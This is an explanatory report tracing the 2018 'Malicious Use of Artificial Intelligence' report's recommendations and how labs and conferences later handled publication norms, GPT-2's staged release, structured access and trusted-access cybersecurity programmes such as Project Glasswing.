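# The 2018 "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" report: its recommendations and what labs and governments did about them

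## What did the 2018 report recommend?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, is a 100-page report on how people could use AI to do deliberate harm and what might stop them. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counts 26 authors from 14 institutions. Brundage worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two academic centres concerned with threats to humanity's future. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. The other authors included staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a think tank) and the security firm Endgame, and academics from several universities.

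The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin co-chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. The organisers invited specialists in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Participants spent the first day on background talks, attack scenarios and possible defences. A smaller group returned on the second day, agreed that somebody should produce a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The plan for a research agenda probably explains why so much of the report consists of questions. People from DeepMind, Google and Microsoft Research attended, but OpenAI was the only leading AI developer whose staff signed the report. The published list of participants includes nobody from a government department.

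Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This definition excludes accidents. They also left out unintended harms such as biased algorithms, indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and the danger that developers racing one another would neglect safety. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years.

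"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covered three domains. Digital security included automated hacking, fraud and attacks on AI systems themselves. Physical security included armed drones and sabotaged self-driving cars, and political security included mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and fabricated video. The EFF, which co-released the report, was especially worried about digital security because it considered ordinary computers too insecure to run important machine learning systems.

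Much of the argument is about how much labour attacks require. A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into handing over money or information. Generic phishing takes little effort but seldom works. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one person and writes to them posing as a friend or colleague, works much better but takes time and skill. If software can do the research and the writing, attackers can target many people without making their messages less convincing. More people can then mount such attacks, and can aim them at victims who were not worth the effort before.

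### The four recommendations

The authors made four recommendations, all of them short and general:

1. Policymakers should collaborate closely with technical researchers to investigate possible malicious uses of AI, prevent them and limit the damage.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. They should let the risk of misuse influence their research priorities and norms, and should approach the relevant actors when they can foresee a harmful application.
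3. The AI community should identify best practices in fields with more mature methods for dual-use problems, such as computer security, and import them where they apply.
4. The same community should actively seek to bring more stakeholders and more kinds of expert into the discussion.

"Dual-use" means usable for both good and harm. For example, a program that searches software for flaws is as useful to someone who wants to exploit them as to someone who wants to fix them.

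Under the first recommendation, policymakers must also avoid impeding research unless a measure is likely to bring commensurate benefits. Workshop participants worried that policymakers who do not understand the technology may write bad rules, and that researchers may avoid discussing misuse for fear of tarnishing their field, losing funding or bringing on premature regulation. The researchers' silence would then leave policymakers less informed. A government that regulated AI heavily, without technical advice and to little effect, would therefore be going against the recommendation. In an interview for Vision's *Artificial Intelligence*, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described closer work between machine learning experts, policymakers, lawyers and social scientists as one of the authors' main aims.

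For the third recommendation, the workshop participants clearly preferred red teaming, which means deliberately attacking one's own system, or hiring others to do so, to find its weaknesses. For the fourth, the report suggested reaching out to civil society, national security experts, ethicists, businesses that build AI into their products, and the general public.

None of the recommendations comes with a deadline, a responsible agency or a measure of success. The first is so broad that a ministry could claim to have followed it after one meeting with computer scientists. The authors knew this and described their work as exploratory, meant to point to areas that deserved study more than to make detailed proposals that might not be viable. The more concrete ideas are in a separate part of the report, which sets out four priority areas for further research.

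### Publication as a research question

The first research area is learning from cybersecurity. It again includes red teaming, along with responsible disclosure, which means privately telling the affected party about a flaw so they can fix it before anyone publishes it. Brundage told Y Combinator (2018) in a podcast that responsible disclosure was pervasive in computer security, but that nobody had yet seriously discussed it for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system. The second area is "exploring different openness models", which concerns how much of their work AI researchers should publish. The third is a culture of responsibility, which includes ethics education and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth is a group of technical and policy measures, including monitoring the world's computing hardware, much as inspectors monitor fissile material, and a law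 requiring bots to identify themselves as bots.

Some readers nevertheless took the report for a call to secrecy. Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* said the researchers recommended withholding or delaying AI findings. Vice quoted the dual-use recommendation correctly, then discussed limits on access without noting that they had a different status in the report. Coverage also differed on the number of recommendations, with Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* listing five.

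The report's four recommendations do not include publishing less. Under the heading of openness, Brundage and colleagues asked whether it might be right to withhold or delay some findings for security reasons and listed mechanisms that might allow it, but said they were not proposing a specific solution. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* also listed the recommendations separately and included openness among the ideas explored in the report.

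The press, OpenAI and the report itself all contributed to the confusion. OpenAI's summary listed pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing as "potential solutions" directly under the advice to acknowledge dual use. Near the end of its strategic analysis, the report said that its recommendations "can and should be acted on today", and the first item it then gave was to analyse new openness models and, where appropriate, experiment with them. The fairest reading is that the report called for trials to start at once but did not conclude that AI researchers in general should publish less.

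### Three ways to share less

Pre-publication risk assessment means judging what harm a result could enable before deciding how much of it to publish. Computer security researchers do this routinely. They often publish a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, and hold back the working attack.

The method depends on openness being a matter of degree. The authors described a scale from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-plain language), to source code, trained models and tutorials. The further a developer goes along it, the less skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result. Developers can also stop between these points, as many groups already did in 2018 by publishing their code without the settings that made it work well.

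At the open end of the scale, the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, matter most today. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Developers can also open up gradually through staged release, publishing a family of models one after another, smallest first, and studying the effects between steps. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

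Brundage and colleagues used voice cloning as their example of something that might be too risky to publish in full. A company called Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer software that could imitate a particular person's speech. Criminals could use such a tool for automated spear phishing, and propagandists could use it for disinformation. A developer who described the result but withheld the trained model would make this misuse harder, but would also hold up legitimate users and security researchers who wanted to test defences against fake voices. Brundage and colleagues did not say how much Lyrebird should release. They asked whether anyone can tell in advance which capabilities are especially open to abuse, and whether formal assessments would be premature while so few critical systems relied on AI.

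The report's second mechanism, central access, lets users query a model on the developer's servers without receiving the code or the weights. The developer can set terms of use, which gives it legal recourse against abusers, and can limit how fast anyone uses the service, which might make mass phishing uneconomical. But central access keeps the underlying technology from well-meaning researchers, and an attacker who sends enough queries can sometimes reconstruct the model from its answers. The report also questions how long central access would remain effective as computing power grew cheaper and more people could build such systems themselves.

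Trusted access goes further by giving a hazardous capability only to vetted people or organisations. The authors called this a sharing regime that favours safety and security, and modelled it on the ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center), through which organisations share information about security threats. Under their proposal, a tool suited to automated hacking might go only to organisations with established security routines, or to ones that accept random inspections by other members or an agreed third party. Members could use the tool to find flaws in software. If they concluded that wider release would do no harm, the developer would publish it.

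"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial advantage. It said that anyone who adopts a more closed practice should explain why publicly, so that others can judge those reasons. It cited biology as a model of healthy argument, because researchers there had openly debated how much to disclose about experiments that make organisms more dangerous.

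But central access also concentrates power in the companies that run the servers, and those companies or their rogue employees could misuse the systems too. Some participants in the Oxford workshop thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI, though the report left it largely outside its scope.

Finally, Brundage and colleagues advised governments to avoid controlling AI the way they had controlled cryptography, or to do so very cautiously. States had tried to restrict the spread of cryptography through export controls, and Brundage and colleagues treated the difficulties that followed as a lesson in poor regulation. AI resembles cryptography in that it consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, has a huge range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. They expected governments to try similar controls on AI, four years before the United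 States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. They also didn't think that restricting code would work by itself, because a determined and well-funded adversary can steal it.

### Objections, and a test

Critics in 2018 made two complaints that were stronger than the one about secrecy. The first, which the analyst Jon Collins made in a blog post quoted by Futurism, was that the report described frightening scenarios but said little about how likely each one was. This criticism is fair because, although the report said the scenarios were not definitive forecasts, a policymaker with a limited budget still has to decide which to prepare for.

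The other complaint was that the danger was not coming soon. Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the security company High-Tech Bridge, told Gizmodo that criminals already used simple machine learning but succeeded because of their victims' basic security failures. He argued that serious AI development took long and expensive investment that criminals could not usually afford, so he saw no substantial new digital risk "in the next five years at least". By late 2026, well after those five years had passed, attackers were handing reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft to AI agents, according to a summary of Anthropic's findings in Schneier (2026), *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report*. By then Google was also warning of attacks with little or no human intervention, as Matthews (2026) reported in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Kolochenko's remark about basic failures has held up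 better. Google's chief threat analyst told reporters that most attackers still go after known, unfixed flaws, only faster and at greater scale.

It is harder to establish whether anyone followed the report's advice than whether its concerns were justified. For example, the report discussed central access, in which customers can query a model but the company keeps the weights private. Companies were already selling image recognition this way when the report came out, and a firm that charges for each query has an obvious commercial reason not to release its model. A firm that keeps its weights private may not be doing so because of the report.

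The best evidence that the report influenced an action is a citation, because a company or government that names the report when explaining a decision had at least come across it. The link is weaker when the only connection is a person who co-wrote the report. Clark and Amodei, for example, later co-founded Anthropic and could have brought ideas there from the Oxford workshop without citing anything. If an action only resembles the report's advice, somebody found the practice worth adopting, but the report may have had no part in the decision.

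## Did AI researchers weigh misuse before publishing?

The first large test of the report's ideas about openness came a year later. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, though it often took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable.

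OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. Its staff feared that people would use the larger versions to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails. They said they were not sure the decision was right, and they acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model. They hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems.

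The 2018 report very likely played some part in OpenAI's decision, though the evidence is mainly shared authorship, which is weaker than a citation. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, three of the seven who signed the announcement, had co-written the report, and two more of its authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on a draft. The ideas also match closely. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and, like the report, pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with a longer history of such debates.

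### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release and a plan to share the larger models privately with research partners. The releases are listed below (OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower parameter counts).

| 2019 | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
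| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others would replicate it, how much legitimate demand there was, and whether anyone was already misusing the smaller model. The 2018 report had described much the same kind of pre-publication risk assessment. Four universities and institutes then studied the unreleased versions, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface.

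Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed news articles written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one cohort judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the most readable GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might, which favoured the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a follow-up in which Kreps and McCain replaced the hand-picking with an automatic filter. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

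In that follow-up, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small last increase as a reason to release the largest model. A weakness of this reasoning is that it compares each model only with the one before, so a developer could take many small steps without ever asking whether the total increase in risk was acceptable. In its August post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI had also written that the credibility research made it more cautious about releasing language models.

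Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. In August it estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. The gap matters because most text online is genuine. Out of a million genuine posts, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 50,000, while one with a 0.1% rate would flag 1,000. OpenAI's November detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI still considered too low to rely on alone.

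The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. The existing detector the centre tried missed most of this output. But it almost never flagged human writing by mistake, so an account would be suspicious if even one or two in a hundred of its posts were flagged. The other two partners, the Universities of Oregon and Texas, worked on bias and on detection.

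OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. Its staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They saw people discussing how to misuse the model, mostly after the press coverage in February, but found no working code and little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI's monitoring is therefore decent evidence about amateurs, but weak evidence about the people with the most skill and money.

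By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own news-writing model, Grover, in stages, and the company Hugging Face held back some of its models. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a similar model in August, partly to show how easy replication was. By November other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, so OpenAI's staged release could hardly still have been limiting access to such models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

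### Did withholding GPT-2 help?

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that by withholding GPT-2, OpenAI had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. In the same article, Peter Eckersley praised staged release as "a useful experiment" and said the debate around it had brought out many subtle points to get right when deciding how to publish risky research. Eckersley was hardly neutral, since he had co-written the 2018 report while at the EFF and by 2019 was director of research at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members included OpenAI.

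OpenAI's results count partly against Cohen. OpenAI built its best detector on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it beat detectors built on GPT-2 models of the same size. Researchers without the weights could also train detectors on the sample outputs that OpenAI published in May. But attackers can fine-tune a model by training it further on text they choose. In one of OpenAI's tests, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews cut a simple detector's accuracy to 76%. Outsiders could not study this problem in the largest model until they had its weights, so Cohen had a point about the attacks that were hardest to detect.

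The EFF, which had co-released the 2018 report, also objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before academics and had published a list of general risks instead of a serious assessment. It rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure because fake news has no software company to warn and give time for a fix, and because, in February, OpenAI had set no date for release. OpenAI later addressed some of these complaints through further release stages and partner studies.

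Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for staged release to be of much use, but that it might set a precedent for future projects. Clark later became warier of acting on speculation. In a 2024 retrospective on GPT-2, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that using imagined future risks to justify present policy was a big problem. He still supported the GPT-2 announcement's advice that governments should monitor how AI spreads and what it can do.

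### When publication helps attackers

The report's third recommendation was to import good practice from fields such as computer security where it applied. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), the latter an author of the report, warned that computer security practice might not apply to the publication of AI research. They observed that OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed from debates about software flaws, with OpenAI taking the term "responsible disclosure". Gokaslan objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, and Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, cited security research when he defended the full release of his team's language model.

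Shevlane and Dafoe asked when publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer depends on several things:

- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another
- whether they have the skill and resources to use what researchers publish
- whether defenders already know about the danger, and how many more people would work on a defence after publication
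- whether an effective defence exists
- how much it costs to put that defence in place everywhere.

Publishing a paper most helps attackers who can apply the work but could not have invented it, because the least capable attackers cannot use the paper and the most capable do not need it. Releasing code mostly helps people with modest skills, while releasing a model's weights helps those who cannot afford to train one.

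Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make about publishing, and set aside the common argument that withholding work is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory assumes the others will publish, all of them will publish.

For software flaws, the answers to most of these questions favor publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may also find the flaw on their own. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys.

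Many misuses of AI look more like the lock problem, because they exploit habits that people have good reasons to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe cited criminals who had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, a danger the 2018 report had raised. A software patch can't stop people from recognising colleagues by their voices. A fake-voice detector might have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Large technology companies would have to build many of the defences, but they gain less from publication because they are also among the most likely to make the relevant discoveries themselves.

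Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not measure this, and they left out the benefits of open science unrelated to security. Their argument supports judging each kind of research separately rather than secrecy in general.

The EFF had made much the same observation, that society cannot patch itself the way a company patches software, but drew the opposite conclusion. It expected powerful institutions to reproduce GPT-2 whatever OpenAI did, so it thought delay would only leave the public less prepared. Shevlane and Dafoe replied to this kind of argument that less capable attackers also matter. The disagreement is about who the likely attackers are, and GPT-2 did not settle it because OpenAI could observe only the less capable ones.

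### Rules for the whole field

OpenAI could not set norms for the field alone and asked for help early. It co-hosted a discussion with the Partnership on AI in 2019 and then joined the Partnership's project on publication norms. That project produced *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which cites the 2018 report for its account of malicious uses. It makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should disclose more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it took, and should make it normal to discuss those consequences. Research leaders should review possible harms earlier and praise staff who find them. Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review and set up a separate review for risky papers.

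None of the Partnership's six recommendations is to publish less. The Partnership had found no consensus at its meetings, where some researchers thought the consequences of their work were outside their remit and others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

The largest experiment with such rules took place in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and the shortest read "Not applicable". Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed for theoretical work. The rate was 25% among theory papers and 2% among applied ones. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

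Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" per statement and 3.6 for "negative". Word counts are a crude measure, but authors had an incentive to stress benefits, since few want to give reviewers a reason to dislike their paper. They also had little official guidance. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), authors were unsure how anyone would assess the statements and wanted examples to follow.

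Some authors thought hard about possible harms, and Ashurst and colleagues counted this as a benefit. But the statements covered many topics, including privacy and fairness, so they are only indirect evidence about malicious use. They also do not show whether anyone changed or withheld a result, because the dataset contains only papers that the conference accepted and published.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist. NeurIPS (2021) said the checklist would cover more aspects of responsible research and fit them better into the writing of papers, and drew on a survey of authors and a workshop. These rules match the report's second recommendation, on taking dual use seriously, but judging by its explanation, the conference based them on its own experience.

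NeurIPS still required the checklist in 2026, and papers submitted without one are rejected (NeurIPS, 2026; NeurIPS guidelines). Authors must say whether they discussed potential negative impacts, including malicious uses, where appropriate. For example, a paper that improves an image generator might mention deepfakes, but one on a faster general training method need not. Authors must also say whether they have safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

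As a second check, NeurIPS told reviewers in 2025 to flag questionable papers, which then went to ethics reviewers. Under the 2026 rules, ethics reviewers can only comment, but the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and requires authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

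These rules make authors consider misuse, or at least answer a question about it, but researchers fill in the checklist only after they finish the work, and NeurIPS lets them post the paper online before review. The conference has also tried automating part of the check. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 test in which authors volunteered 234 papers for a language model to check against the submission standards.

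### Safety or commercial advantage?

The 2018 report had warned against citing misuse as a cover for commercial secrecy. The EFF raised a related worry about GPT-2, arguing that private laboratories already had reasons to keep their data and code to themselves and published only because of a culture of openness. If a respected laboratory broke with that culture on safety grounds, the EFF argued, others might find it convenient to do the same.

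OpenAI's later conduct gives this worry some support. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had trained the model to predict text, using publicly available and licensed data, and then fine-tuned it with human feedback. It withheld further details of the data and method, as well as the model's size and hardware, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

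OpenAI publicly explained why it withheld details of GPT-4, as the 2018 report had asked, and was open about its commercial motive. But it gave the commercial and safety reasons in one sentence, without saying which details it withheld for which reason. For GPT-2, it had described the model's size and training in a paper, listed the harms it feared and later published evidence about them, so critics could dispute each part of its reasoning. It also published a long account of GPT-4's risks, but outsiders had little basis for judging whether withholding details such as the number of parameters prevented any of them.

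The commercial motive seems to have been even stronger at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the lab had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important generative AI research. The researchers described an effort to protect Google's competitive position. GPT-2 probably didn't cause this change, since by 2025 language models were the basis of a large and fiercely competitive industry, and companies had ample reason to stop publishing their methods.

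### Open-weight models

Many developers still publish their models' weights, which is a separate decision from publishing methods. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and trail the strongest closed models by some months. A lab that withholds a new model for safety reasons can therefore expect a comparable one to be freely available before long. OpenAI was in the same position with GPT-2, though models are now far more capable. A delay of several months is useful if defenders use it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the next open-weight model could find.

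Developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so assessing misuse does little good unless it happens before release. Developers have been inconsistent about this. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI released the models after concluding that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 without a comparable assessment, and added safety tests to the paper when it appeared in Nature that September.

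## Did AI companies adopt controlled access and security practices?

Central access became the normal way to sell a language model. In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an interface for querying GPT-3 on its servers. This let the company control what each customer did with the model, whereas with GPT-2 it could only choose which files to publish and when.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) describes how OpenAI controlled the use of GPT-3. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, including writing social media posts. It could monitor customers, cap their queries and block anyone who broke the rules. Because it ran the servers, it could also loosen the rules as easily as tighten them. In 2021 OpenAI was discouraging customers from building open-ended chatbots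 on GPT-3, though a bot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. The following year it released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot.

Shevlane thought OpenAI controlled access to its models partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared people would use freely available models to mass-produce disinformation. OpenAI's staff certainly knew the 2018 report's argument for central access, but the commercial motive alone would probably have been enough.

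### Structured access

Shevlane called this approach "structured access". He started from the fact that a trained model is both information, which people can copy and study, and a tool, which they can use. A developer who publishes the model hands over both. Holding back some of the information doesn't solve the problem, because any amount that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones.

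His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. Its developers published the model without the last piece of code, which produces the text. Users could not use the model unless they found substitute code online, which then gave them unrestricted use. Recipients can also pass on whatever they have downloaded.

Under structured access, people can use a model without getting the information they would need to rebuild it. The developer limits who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from copying it or retraining it to remove its safeguards. Shevlane did not count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse in general, not just at propaganda, and people who downloaded them could alter them freely.

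Shevlane suggested ways to address the 2018 report's concern that central access would shut out well-meaning researchers. For example, a researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. He also proposed a shared hosting service, where experts would set access rules for many developers' models. The link to the 2018 report is documented, since Shevlane cited it on malicious intent and thanked two of its authors, Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, for comments.

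He also addressed the objection that structured access gives AI developers too much power. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release shares less power than it seems to, because it lets each user do as they like but gives them no say over what others do. That is a good argument for public rules, but a less persuasive defence of companies that write the rules themselves. In 2026 the leading companies were still mostly writing their own, for tools that had become much more dangerous.

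### Project Glasswing

The 2018 report's example of trusted access was a hacking tool shared only among organisations with good security. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic set up a very similar arrangement for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding software flaws and writing exploits (working attacks that use them). In one test, the previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

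Anthropic did not release the model publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and share what they learned as far as they could.

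One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Willison checked the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first two months. Anthropic was also scanning over 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May, these scans had found 23,019 possible flaws, of which Anthropic rated 6,202 high or critical, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reported. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged more than 90% to be real.

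In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

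Glasswing is probably the closest match to any of the report's proposals, but Anthropic's announcements of it do not cite the report. The known connection is personal, through Clark and Amodei. The 2018 proposal allowed for inspections by other members or a third party, whereas in Glasswing Anthropic chooses the members and sets their security requirements.

### Fable and Mythos

Two months after launching Glasswing, Anthropic released a model of this kind under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that detect risky requests, for example about hacking or biology, and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards are triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. Later in June,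 the US government temporarily suspended access to both models.

In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit |
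| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Individuals must show government photo ID. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it runs background checks and prove its expertise, for instance with a testing accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government, and moved existing Glasswing members into that tier. By default, it records members' activity to look for abuse, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion. In all tiers, it forbids extortion and physical damage, among other things.

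Anthropic continued the split with version 5.2 on 9 November. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both models, so vetted customers don't pay extra for the version with fewer limits.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find flaws in code can come from a defender or an attacker, and that blocking every such request would hinder defenders. OpenAI therefore decided to check who was asking.

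OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access in place by May. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, though it still blocked requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A small group that protects critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

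At first, OpenAI gave everyone the basic model and verified thousands of individuals for the next level, while Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a model that nobody else could use. A wide programme reaches more defenders, including people who maintain important software in their spare time, but is more likely to admit an impostor. By October Anthropic had moved towards OpenAI's approach, with a public model and a tier open to individuals.

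### Who chooses the trusted?

These programmes let AI companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also noted that selective access lets the companies make money from a dangerous capability while keeping it from people who would misuse it.

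Anthropic has partly addressed this. At the launch it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work, and in October it published its criteria, so applicants know what they have to prove. But Anthropic still makes the decision, and applicants it rejects can only reapply to Anthropic. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether an applicant's government could force the applicant to hand over access. These precautions are sensible, but they will exclude some honest defenders because of where they work.

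People outside the programme disagreed about whether it was justified. Willison, who had no access, noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was warranted and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release details.

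Anthropic had a reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash that will let outsiders check later that it had already found the flaw. In May it also opened a public ledger of flaws. Neither the hashes nor the ledger lets outsiders compare Mythos with rival models, so they don't settle Schneier's main dispute.

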